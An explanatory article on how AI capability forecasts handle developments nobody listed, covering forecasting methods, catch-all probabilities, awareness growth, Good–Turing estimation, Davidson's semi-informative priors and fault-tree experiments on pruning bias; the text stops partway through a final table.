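# How AI capability forecasts deal with developments nobody listed

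## What an AI capability forecast lists, and what can fall outside the list

An AI capability forecast estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date, or when they will be able to do a particular thing. Government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use these forecasts to plan. The forecasts are often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term that usually means a system able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Others predict something narrower, such as the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI models.

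One of the better-known successes is a chess forecast that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made in 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) treat this as an exception. They say most earlier attempts to forecast AI did poorly, and suspect this was because forecasters chose targets much vaguer than a chess rating.

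Russell and Norvig could draw their line because they had already decided what to measure. That decision also limited what the line could show, since a chart of chess ratings contains no information about when a program will translate Chinese. Every forecaster first chooses what to measure, and AI can then develop in ways that choice left out.

### Five kinds of forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, sorts the quantitative methods into expert surveys, crowd platforms and prediction markets, compute-based models, and trend extrapolation. It treats scenario writing as a complement to these four. This classification is fairly conventional. Six years earlier, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had divided the field into statistical and judgmental methods, with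 scenario analysis as a separate, auxiliary technique. Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review, while the human authors gave direction, checked facts and revised. They report that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist, and that they checked every citation against its source.

The people who run **expert surveys** have to write the questions before any researcher answers, and the wording matters a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116. If a respondent expects something important that no question covers, the survey doesn't record it. Brundage (2015) complained in *Modeling Progress in AI* that people who try to predict AI mostly ask about one milestone,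 "human-level AI", and so have little to offer on progress that falls short of it, goes beyond it, or runs in some other direction.

**Forecasting platforms** such as Metaculus and Manifold collect probabilities from many people, so they too need questions written in advance. They also need resolution criteria, the rules that settle which answer was correct. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has eight answers, from "below 155" to "185 or more", one named organisation whose published figure counts, and a rule for what happens if that organisation changes its method. The answers cover every possible score, but the market registers only the score, so it will resolve normally even if the most important AI development of 2026 never shows up in the index.

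**Compute-based models** rest on one quantity that the modeller believes matters, the amount of computation needed to train a system with the target capability. The modeller estimates that amount and projects when somebody will be able to afford it. The most influential example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which uses the computation done by brains and by evolution as reference points. Sarma and colleagues point out that the step from enough computation to AGI is an assumption in such models. Older evidence also suggests that progress in computing did not come from hardware alone. Brundage cites a 2013 analysis by Katja Grace of several areas of computing, in which better algorithms contributed between 50 and 100 percent as much as better hardware. A forecaster who counted only hardware would therefore have left out between a third and a half of the improvement. Later modellers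 include a term for algorithms, but they have to guess its future growth, and laboratories do not publish all of their techniques.

In **trend extrapolation**, the forecaster picks a metric, decides what curve its measurements follow, and extends that curve. Two metrics are very common in AI forecasting.

The first is the *time horizon*, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

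The other is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from several dozen benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

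METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's ECI both leave things out, as both organisations acknowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that they are self-contained, and that a computer can score them. Most jobs are messier. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing and operating a screen. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a forecaster who watches only the ECI could miss it.

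Forecasters who extrapolate a trend must also choose which curve to fit. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. It decided against a logistic curve, the S-shape that levels off at a ceiling, partly because it had seen no slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a sensible way to choose a curve for the existing data, but it cannot rule out a later bend. Sarma and colleagues write, "Trend extrapolation assumes continuity", and add that the method cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Forecasters can and should draw wide error bars around the line, but the width usually comes from how much the series has varied in the past, which may be a poor guide to the size of a break.

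For a **scenario set**, the writer chooses a small number of futures and describes each in some detail. In one, AI might improve steadily in public view, and in another, very fast inside a single laboratory. This is the only one of the five methods that deals naturally with qualitative change, because a story can contain an event that no past data would suggest. Critics reply that a story can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible. A small set also leaves out many possible futures. In their own review, for example, Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue at some rate. They name a long stagnation as a real possibility but say that they do not develop it in detail. Readers at least know about that gap, but a future that the writer never thought of is harder to deal with.

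### Three ways to escape a forecast

A hypothetical benchmark called Ledger consists of several hundred sets of company accounts with errors planted in them. An AI system's score is the percentage of errors it finds. In January 2027, a forecaster publishes two predictions. The first is that the best score at the end of the year will be between 40 and 55, with 80% confidence. The second is that some system will reach 90 between 2029 and 2033, also with 80% confidence, and that it will do so by one of two pathways: a larger model, or a present-day model with more time to work on each set of accounts.

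Suppose a larger model of the type the forecaster had in mind scores 71 in December 2027. This is an *interval miss*, because the forecaster asked the right question but gave a range that was too low.

Suppose instead that the score stays within the range in 2027, and that a system reaches 90 in 2030. The system is a small, cheap model attached to a rule-based program that turns accounts into equations and checks whether they balance. The forecaster predicted the capability and its date correctly, but nobody had listed this way of reaching it, so it is an *unlisted route*. Anyone grading the forecast only on its date would give it full credit.

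Now suppose that the best score in December 2027 is 48, almost exactly in the middle of the range. That same month, investigators discover that systems trained on Ledger can also forge accounts well enough to get past human auditors. The forecaster had asked no question about forgery and written no scenario that included it. The ability to forge accounts is an *unlisted outcome*, so the published predictions still look perfect.

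These categories can overlap. A new pathway has its own schedule, so if the small model had reached 90 in 2028, the forecaster would have had both an unlisted pathway and an interval miss. The boundaries also depend on how specific the forecaster's descriptions are. If the forecaster had added a third pathway, "or some better method", the list would have covered the small model. The distinction is therefore partly a matter of wording. But adding "some better method" only makes the list formally complete. The forecaster would be about as surprised as before, because the phrase includes no date and nothing to watch for.

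The reason to keep the three apart is that a fix for one does little for the others.

A forecaster can learn from an interval miss by comparing the result, 71, with the range of 40 to 55. Doing the same for many other questions shows whether the ranges are too narrow or too low, and the forecaster can then widen or shift them. However, users learn very little from a very wide range.

When a capability arrives by an unlisted route, a wider range of dates helps only in predicting the date. Suppose a regulator had read the Ledger forecast and decided to monitor the largest training runs, expecting one of them to produce a score of 90. The regulator would have missed the small model, however wide the range was. It would have needed a better search for routes, or a statement of how likely the capability was to arrive by an unlisted one, together with a habit of checking small models' Ledger scores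 too.

A forecaster can't widen the range for an outcome that no question covered. The error also doesn't appear in the forecaster's record, so even someone who reviews every past prediction will learn nothing from it. Somebody has to look for the missing questions. Otherwise, people who rely on the forecast need plans that still work if the list is incomplete. Sarma and colleagues recommend roughly this to governments when they ask for strategies that can adapt to unanticipated developments.

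### Two scores for the same forecaster

Two measures capture the difference. *Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fell inside the forecaster's stated ranges, which one then compares with the share that the ranges promised. Ranges at 80% confidence should contain about 80% of outcomes; if they contain 50%, the forecaster was overconfident. *List coverage* is the share of the developments that mattered which had been on the forecaster's list beforehand:

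interval coverage = outcomes inside the stated ranges ÷ questions with a known outcome

list coverage = important developments that were on the list ÷ all important developments

A forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each publish 20 ranges at 80% confidence about AI in accountancy. When the forecast period ends, a panel of accountants names the ten developments that mattered most.

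| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the stated ranges | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Interval coverage (promised: 80%) | 80% | 45% |
| Important developments on the list | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| List coverage | 30% | 90% |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they cover a narrow set of things, mostly variations on the Ledger score. Ben thought of forgery, small models and nearly everything else, but he was badly overconfident about the numbers. An investor whose returns depend on Ledger scores would get more from Ana's forecasts. A regulator deciding what to prepare for would probably learn more from Ben's, if someone else redid his ranges.

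The forecaster sets the denominator for interval coverage by choosing which questions to ask, and can raise the score by asking easy ones. The denominator for list coverage is the set of developments that turned out to be important, which people can only agree on afterwards. They also have to agree on how closely an entry must match the event, such as whether "AI will disrupt auditing" counts as having foreseen forged accounts. A lenient judge would let Ben score highly with a page of vague phrases, so the matching rules need to be set before the period ends.

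There is also some tension between the two goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want well-specified targets that anyone can evaluate without dispute, since otherwise nobody learns whether the forecaster was right. Brundage wants a richer account of progress than a prediction of when a single milestone will arrive. Both are reasonable, but precise questions are usually narrow. Sarma and colleagues describe this problem on forecasting platforms, where questions need verifiable resolution criteria and so define "AGI" as something more limited than most people mean by the word. Asking a great many narrow questions can compensate, but somebody still has to think of each one.

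Interval coverage is also much easier to measure than list coverage. Metaculus publishes a track record, so anyone can check how often its forecasts on resolved questions came true. But such a record contains only questions that somebody asked. To measure list coverage, someone has to find out from other sources what happened in AI over the same years and compare it with what the forecasters had written down.

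## Probability for outcomes nobody has listed

Until the forecast period is over, a forecaster can only estimate how likely the list is to be incomplete, usually by adding a "none of these" entry and giving it a probability, called the *residual probability*. Psychologists have run experiments on how people choose this number, but the standard rules of probability give very little guidance on what it should be or how evidence should change it.

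### Scoring evidence against "none of these"

The standard method for revising probabilities is Bayes' rule. The forecaster takes each option's probability, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that option were true, and divides by the total so that everything adds up to one again:

P(option given evidence) = P(evidence given option) × P(option) ÷ the sum of these products over all options

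A forecaster asks which pathway will first bring an AI system to a score of 90 on Ledger, the hypothetical accounts benchmark, and gives 50% to a larger model, 30% to a present-day model with more working time, and 20% to "none of these". Then several laboratories train much larger models, and their Ledger scores barely rise. The forecaster thinks this result had a 10% chance if a larger model is the right answer, and a 50% chance if more working time is.

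How likely was the result if the right answer is "none of these"? That depends entirely on what the unlisted pathway is, and the forecaster doesn't know. The best available move is to try several values:

| Assumed chance of the result under "none of these" | Larger model | More working time | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

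The residual probability started at 20% and could now be anything from 0 to 50%. The forecaster has still learned that more working time is three times as likely as a larger model, since this holds in every row. Only their likelihood relative to the unlisted pathway is undetermined.

The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this difficulty with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and he thought it was "just not true" that anyone can ever list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Likelihoods, which measure how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence, don't have to add up to any particular total. A statistician can therefore compare two stated hypotheses and ignore the rest, which is all the three-to-one ratio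 does.

Deleting "none of these" would make the arithmetic work, but it would also give the unlisted pathways a probability of zero. Because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, the forecaster would stay certain that one of the two listed pathways was right, whatever the laboratories reported.

### The catch-all and Stanford's argument from history

The option "none of these" is usually called the *catch-all hypothesis*, a name the philosopher Abner Shimony gave it in 1970. He wanted scientists to judge only seriously proposed hypotheses, let the catch-all stand for everything else, and add new proposals to the list as they came in. Careful forecasters do much the same, but this approach leaves open how much probability to give the catch-all.

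Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues that unlisted possibilities should often get a lot of probability. He criticizes eliminative inference, in which an investigator rules out rival theories until one remains and then concludes that it is true. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, models this with Shimony's catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. As evidence counts against the rivals, the surviving theory's probability rises, but the inference is only warranted if there is no good reason to think that plausible theories are missing from the list. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised the same worry before Stanford, asking "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou's 2022 seminar notes, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*).

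Stanford adds historical evidence that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when nobody had yet thought of another that fitted the evidence of the day about as well. Newton's contemporaries, for example, could not have compared his mechanics with Einstein's. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in a similar position, at least in fundamental science. If the same holds for forecasting, failing to think of another pathway is weak evidence that none exists, since earlier forecasters would also have failed shortly before a new one appeared. How often past lists turned out to be incomplete is better evidence.

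Critics of Stanford's argument reply that earlier scientists failed to think of their successors' theories because of the particular circumstances they worked in, as Sample recounts in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2022). If those circumstances have changed, the past failures are weaker evidence about the present. Magnus, in *What's new about the New Induction?*, objects instead that the argument restates familiar philosophical problems.

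The first reply has some merit for AI. Forecasters in 2026 have experience that those in 1990 lacked, such as that of training a program on a large part of the internet. But they presumably lack some experience that forecasters in 2040 will have. The reply is therefore a reason to distrust any exact rate of omission taken from history, but a poor reason to set the residual near zero.

Forecasts are also less vulnerable than theories to unlisted alternatives, because a forecast has a date. Stanford's argument about theories requires only that an alternative exists, but an alternative affects a forecast only if it occurs by that date. It may be nearly certain that somebody could reach 90 on Ledger by a pathway nobody has described, and still quite unlikely that anyone will do it before 2030.

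### What to do when a new option appears

Eventually somebody describes one of the missing options. Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for considering a possibility for the first time. Sometimes the new possibility only divides an old one, as when "a larger model" becomes "a larger model trained on text" and "a larger model trained on accounts". An option outside everything on the list is harder to handle. Bayes' rule can't give it a probability, because the rule only revises probabilities the forecaster already has.

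In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that when people become aware of a new outcome, the ratios between the probabilities of the old outcomes should stay the same.

Suppose a second Ledger forecaster lists three pathways and leaves no residual: a larger model at 50%, more working time at 30%, and better training data at 20%. A colleague then suggests the small model with a rule-based program. The forecaster decides that this deserves 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other three must share the remaining 80% in the old proportions of 5 to 3 to 2:

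| Pathway | Before | After, with ratios kept |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 50% | 40% |
| More working time | 30% | 24% |
| Better training data | 20% | 16% |
| Small model with rule-based program | – | 20% |

The rule determines the first three numbers once the forecaster has chosen the last, but it doesn't help choose that last number, which is usually the one the forecaster most wants to know.

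A forecaster who did leave a residual can take the new option's probability from it. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) develops this approach as "open-minded Bayesianism". When somebody states a new theory, the reasoner splits the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and the ratios among the older theories again stay fixed. The paper also represents the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In the first Ledger example, the forecaster would report the whole range from 0 to 50%, which is awkward for anyone who wants one number but fairly represents what the forecaster knows.

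The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality doesn't generally require keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, even though doing so sounds like a cautious way to leave alone whatever the news doesn't affect. They give informal counterexamples in which the new possibility should alter the balance between the old ones.

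Such a case is easy to construct for Ledger. On hearing of the small model with its rule-based program, the forecaster realises why it might work: most of the planted errors would show up if someone patiently checked that the columns balanced. A present-day model with more working time could also do those checks, while a larger model would gain much less from its size. So the forecaster moves to 25% for a larger model, 40% for more working time, 15% for better data and 20% for the newcomer. This revision seems sensible, but it breaks the rule because it changes the ratio between the first two from 5:3 to 5:8.

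A defender of the rule could answer that the case combines two changes. The forecaster became aware of a new pathway, which should have left the ratios alone, and also learned a fact about the errors in Ledger, which ordinary Bayesian updating can handle. Steele and Stefánsson think this separation fails in general, because when awareness grows, it becomes unclear which of a person's commitments are old and which are new. In the Ledger case, the forecaster thought about balancing columns as part of understanding the new pathway, and had never assigned that thought a probability. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save part of the rule by dividing the process differently. The reasoner first works out what the possibilities now are, including how the old ones fit among them, and only then extends probabilities to them. He argues that the counterexamples the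 philosopher Anna Mahtani published in 2021 show why the first stage needs its own theory.

A forecaster who adds a new pathway can probably keep the ratios between the old pathways' probabilities fixed by default, if the new pathway is unrelated to what distinguished the old ones. If it changes the forecaster's understanding of the task, the forecaster needs to reconsider the whole list.

None of this gives a probability for developments nobody has described yet. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to make discoveries they can't currently imagine, and showed how such a person's choices could reveal the probability they assign to making one. But this would only identify a probability someone already holds, so it doesn't tell a forecaster what probability to assign.

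### Counting the kinds seen once

One way to estimate the probability of an unlisted outcome is to use the rate at which new things have appeared in the past. *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*, in the Oberwolfach series Snapshots of modern mathematics, describes how the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a formula for the chance of meeting something new during the Second World War.

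Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, explains the problem with garden birds. Someone logs the first thousand birds they see, and 58 of them are blackbirds. The obvious estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a blackbird is 58 in 1,000. Sampson says that this is wrong. If the watcher estimates every species that way, the species in the log use up all the probability, and a nightingale, which does occasionally visit but has not appeared yet, gets none. Good and Turing's estimate of the share to set aside for unseen species is very simple:

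chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all observations

Suppose a forecaster lists 20 AI developments from the last ten years that surprised forecasters. Five are benchmarks beaten years earlier than expected, three are sudden drops in cost, two are new forms of misuse, and two are abilities that came from an unexpected training method. The other eight are each the only one of their kind. Dividing these eight by the total of 20 gives a 40% chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet on the list.

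To see why this works, a forecaster can remove each of the 20 surprises in turn and check whether the other 19 include one of the same kind. They do for the benchmarks, the price drops and the other repeated kinds, but not for the eight singletons. So in 8 of 20 trials, the removed surprise would have been new.

The Good–Turing formula works well when its assumptions hold. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes a test in which a computer drew 100 whole numbers at random between 1 and 1,000, and repeated this five times. On average, the draws left 90.5% of the numbers unseen. The Good–Turing estimates averaged 89.6%, although individual estimates ranged from 84% to 96%.

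With 20 observations the error can be much larger. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a bound on the gap between the estimate and the truth that depends only on the number of observations. At 95% confidence, the bound for 20 observations is about 9.8, which guarantees nothing because both quantities are between 0 and 1. The bound falls below 1 only at nearly 6,000 observations, and nobody has that many AI surprises to count. The bound has to hold for any population, so typical errors are far smaller.

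AI progress also violates the formula's assumption that observations are independent draws from one unchanging population, like birds in a stable garden. The supply of possible AI surprises changes every time researchers find a new method or companies build larger data centres. Surprises also arrive together. The page with the random-number test includes a warning about animals that move in herds, and one new training technique can easily produce several related surprises in a single year. These would fill the record with repeats and lower the estimate, even if new techniques were appearing as fast as ever.

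The estimate also depends on how the forecaster sorts surprises into kinds, and AI surprises have no equivalent of a bird-watcher's field guide. If the forecaster decides that two of the eight singletons are the same kind, six are left and the estimate drops to 30%. If the two cases of misuse are instead counted as different kinds, there are ten singletons and the estimate rises to 50%. Describing every surprise in enough detail would make all 20 different kinds and raise the estimate to 100%.

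Even a good estimate covers only a limited stretch of the future. In *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, Good and Toulmin studied how many new species a second sample will contain. They found that when the second sample is more than twice the size of the first, the error is generally too large for the estimate to be useful without modification. A mathematical correction makes the estimate partly usable up to about five times the size of the first sample. Without that correction, the forecaster with 20 surprises can say something about the next 40 at most.

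The 40% is the chance that the next surprise, if there is one, will be of a new kind, so the forecaster must still estimate how often surprises happen. If there is a 50% chance of one surprise next year and almost no chance of more, the probability of a new kind of surprise next year is 20%. The formula does not estimate how much that surprise will matter. It is best used to check a residual probability that somebody chose by feel. A forecaster who has assigned 2% to "none of these" should be able to explain what has changed since the last eight unprecedented surprises.

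### Davidson's forecast without pathways

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecasts AGI without listing pathways to it. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Tom Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and had since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and whether AGI existed yet. Because the forecast does not depend on a list of pathways, it does not fail if AGI arrives by a route nobody listed. It can still miss an outcome nobody listed, because someone had to name AGI as the thing to predict.

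Davidson starts with Laplace's rule for events about which we know only how often they have happened. After N failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(N + 2). If each year of research counts as one try, researchers had failed 64 times by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% by 2036. But with N = 0, the rule implausibly gives the field a 50% chance of building AGI in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each try is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%.

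Davidson keeps the structure and replaces the 50% with a first-year chance, p, that the forecaster has to justify. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success next year after n failed years is:

1 ÷ (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300, the forecaster in effect starts with an imaginary record of one success in 300 attempts, then adds a failure for every real year without AGI. If the field has failed for 70 years by the end of 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or about 0.27%. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, so the chance of AGI within those ten years is about 2.6%.

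The answer depends heavily on p:

| First-year chance p | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI greatly lower the forecast of someone who started at Laplace's 50%, but barely change the forecast of someone who started at 1/1000. Davidson concludes that these failures are weaker evidence that AGI is far off than people who cite them think. A very low forecast has to come from a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

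Davidson estimates p using four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The most informative, in his view, is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and adjusts the probability downwards because the list leaves out failures. This gives a conservative estimate of 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance within a century of effort, and an optimistic estimate of 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures give about 1/170, although he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest that p should be below 1/130. His last class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, suggests a ceiling of 1/100, because a higher value would predict implausibly many breakthroughs.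 He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

The method therefore still relies on a list, of four reference classes. Davidson chose these classes because he could get numbers out of them, as he says, and his reviewers suggested others. A forecaster who thought of a better comparison might arrive at a probability several times higher or lower.

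The other large choice is what counts as one attempt. Switching from years to months doesn't change the forecast if the forecaster lowers p to match. But Davidson also defines attempts by the inputs to research. In one version, an attempt is each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If that total grows at 4.3% a year, his benchmark for a typical field, there are about four attempts a year. At 11%, his estimate for AI, there are more than ten. In another version, an attempt is each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop any one system, which has grown faster still. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% with years as attempts, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. After weighing these together and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrives at 8%, with a range from 1 to 18%.

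Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's report, sets out the assumption that critics find hardest to accept. The model treats AI research as a series of separate attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success, like tosses of a biased coin. But real research builds on itself, and nobody could have made AGI in 1957. Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it matters less than it seems. He built alternative models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These give a much lower chance of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because he treats the number of remaining steps as uncertain, which leaves open the possibility that only one remains.

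Some academics who reviewed the report were uneasy about giving a single probability for something so uncertain, or thought such a simple model was better suited to estimating a median date than the chance of success in the next few years. Davidson responds to the first concern by giving a wide range and warning readers not to read anything into digits beyond the first. The second concern is harder to dismiss, because the report's main result was the chance of success over the next 15 years.

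Another critic thought Davidson had been too hard on Laplace's rule. Davidson replied with an example in the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. The rule made AGI by 2020 nearly certain, so the absence of AGI is strong evidence against it. The probability that AGI is impossible rises to 92%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 1.6%. If the same person had instead started with a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability of impossibility would reach only 29% and the forecast for 2036 would be 6.3%, so the less optimistic starting point gives the higher forecast. In the same discussion, Davidson admitted that he had chosen his range for p knowing that nobody had built AGI, and that this might have made the range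 too conservative.

Davidson also deliberately left everything that AI systems have done out of his model, and offered the result as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence. He wrote in 2021 that the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. In 2026, the formula gives 0.27% for the coming year without accounting for any model released since then, and the omission may well make that number too low.

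## Experiments on how people judge what a list leaves out

Forecasters mostly choose a residual probability by feel. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1970s, usually by removing entries from a list and measuring how much probability people then give to everything not listed.

### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the classic experiment in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories, and theirs covered a car failing to start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". Students looked at the tree and estimated how many of every 100 trip delays caused by starting failures belonged to each branch.

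Other students saw a tree with three branches missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions, which told everyone that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". So the students knew that "all other problems" covered whatever the tree left out.

Students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Someone who doesn't see the first three should move their probability to the last, which makes 46.8%. The students who saw that shorter tree gave it 14.0%. A second shortened tree gave a similar result, and so did a test of professional garage mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

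| Subjects shown a short tree | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | What it should have become | What it became | Share of the missing probability that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

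Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing the mechanics moved 41% of the probability and the students only 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so the gap is uncertain. A later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still moved too little, an effect psychologists now call *pruning bias*.

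Most of the probability that belonged to the omitted branches went to the branches people could see. The first group of students raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%, the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%, and that of other engine problems from 7.6% to 11.6%. The ratios between these three hardly changed, so the students were consistent about how the visible causes compared with each other and badly wrong only about how much those causes covered. The other two groups changed the ratios more, so the first group's consistency may be partly luck.

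In the table, "should" is based on another group's judgments, not on repair records, so the experiment measured inconsistency. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Naming the starting system, ignition and mischief separately on the full tree may likewise have inflated their shares, which would make 46.8% too high a target. But that figure would have to be far too high to explain the result. Even if the three branches deserved only half of what the first group gave them, "all other problems" should have received about 27%.

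In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from any cause to be less likely than did students who saw the full tree. If the same is true of forecasts about whether an AI capability will be developed at all, a person who sees two pathways to the capability will tend to think it less likely than a person who sees six, even if both know that other pathways may exist.

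### Forgetting, ambiguity and trust

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for pruning bias.

The first explanation was *availability*. People judge something as likely when examples come to mind easily, and they are less likely to think of the ignition system when the tree doesn't mention it. The second was *ambiguity*. People may think of a missing cause but assign it to a branch that is still shown. Someone who remembers a corroded cable could reasonably count it as a battery problem, even if it belonged to a missing branch. The third was *credibility*. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, so little can be left for "all other problems".

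Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the fault tree more or less credible. In separate tasks, they had people produce causes of the fault, which isolated availability, and sort causes into categories, which measured ambiguity. Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers couldn't remove added to it. Subjects had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility caused none of the underestimation.

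The last result suggests that a disclaimer is unlikely to fix the problem. A warning that the tree was incomplete didn't help Fischhoff's students enough. It might have corrected them if they had simply trusted the tree too much, but people who can't think of the missing causes have little to base a larger estimate on.

Slovic and colleagues describe other evidence that people rely on what comes to mind. In one study, people estimated how often Americans died of 41 different causes, and they wrongly judged homicide more common than diabetes or stomach cancer. Their estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths from each cause reported in two newspapers (0.89 and 0.85, after controlling for the true frequencies). This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already worry about. Similarly, Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living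 on flood plains treated the floods they had recently seen as roughly the largest possible.

Engineers also leave branches out of real safety analyses. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the core, which its designers meant to be independent. But the designers had not separated the control cables, so a single fire damaged all five systems.

### Support theory

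In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, which explains why a category gets more probability when a list names its parts. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, sets out its formula:

judged probability of an option = support for that option ÷ total support for all the options shown

Support is a non-negative number for how strong the case for an option seems. It depends on how somebody describes the option, which is where the theory departs from ordinary probability. Two separate descriptions have at least as much support together as one description that covers both:

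support(A or B) ≤ support(A) + support(B)

Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, describe an experiment about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would "not result in a guilty verdict". Another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher, although both descriptions refer to the same event. According to support theory, the longer description may have reminded people of hung juries, or just made a possibility they already knew about more prominent.

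The forecaster with the hypothetical Ledger benchmark can show how this works on a list with a residual. Suppose the pathways to a score of 90 have the following support:

| Option shown | Support with a short list | Probability | Support with a longer list | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 5 | 50% | 5 | 42% |
| More working time | 3 | 30% | 3 | 25% |
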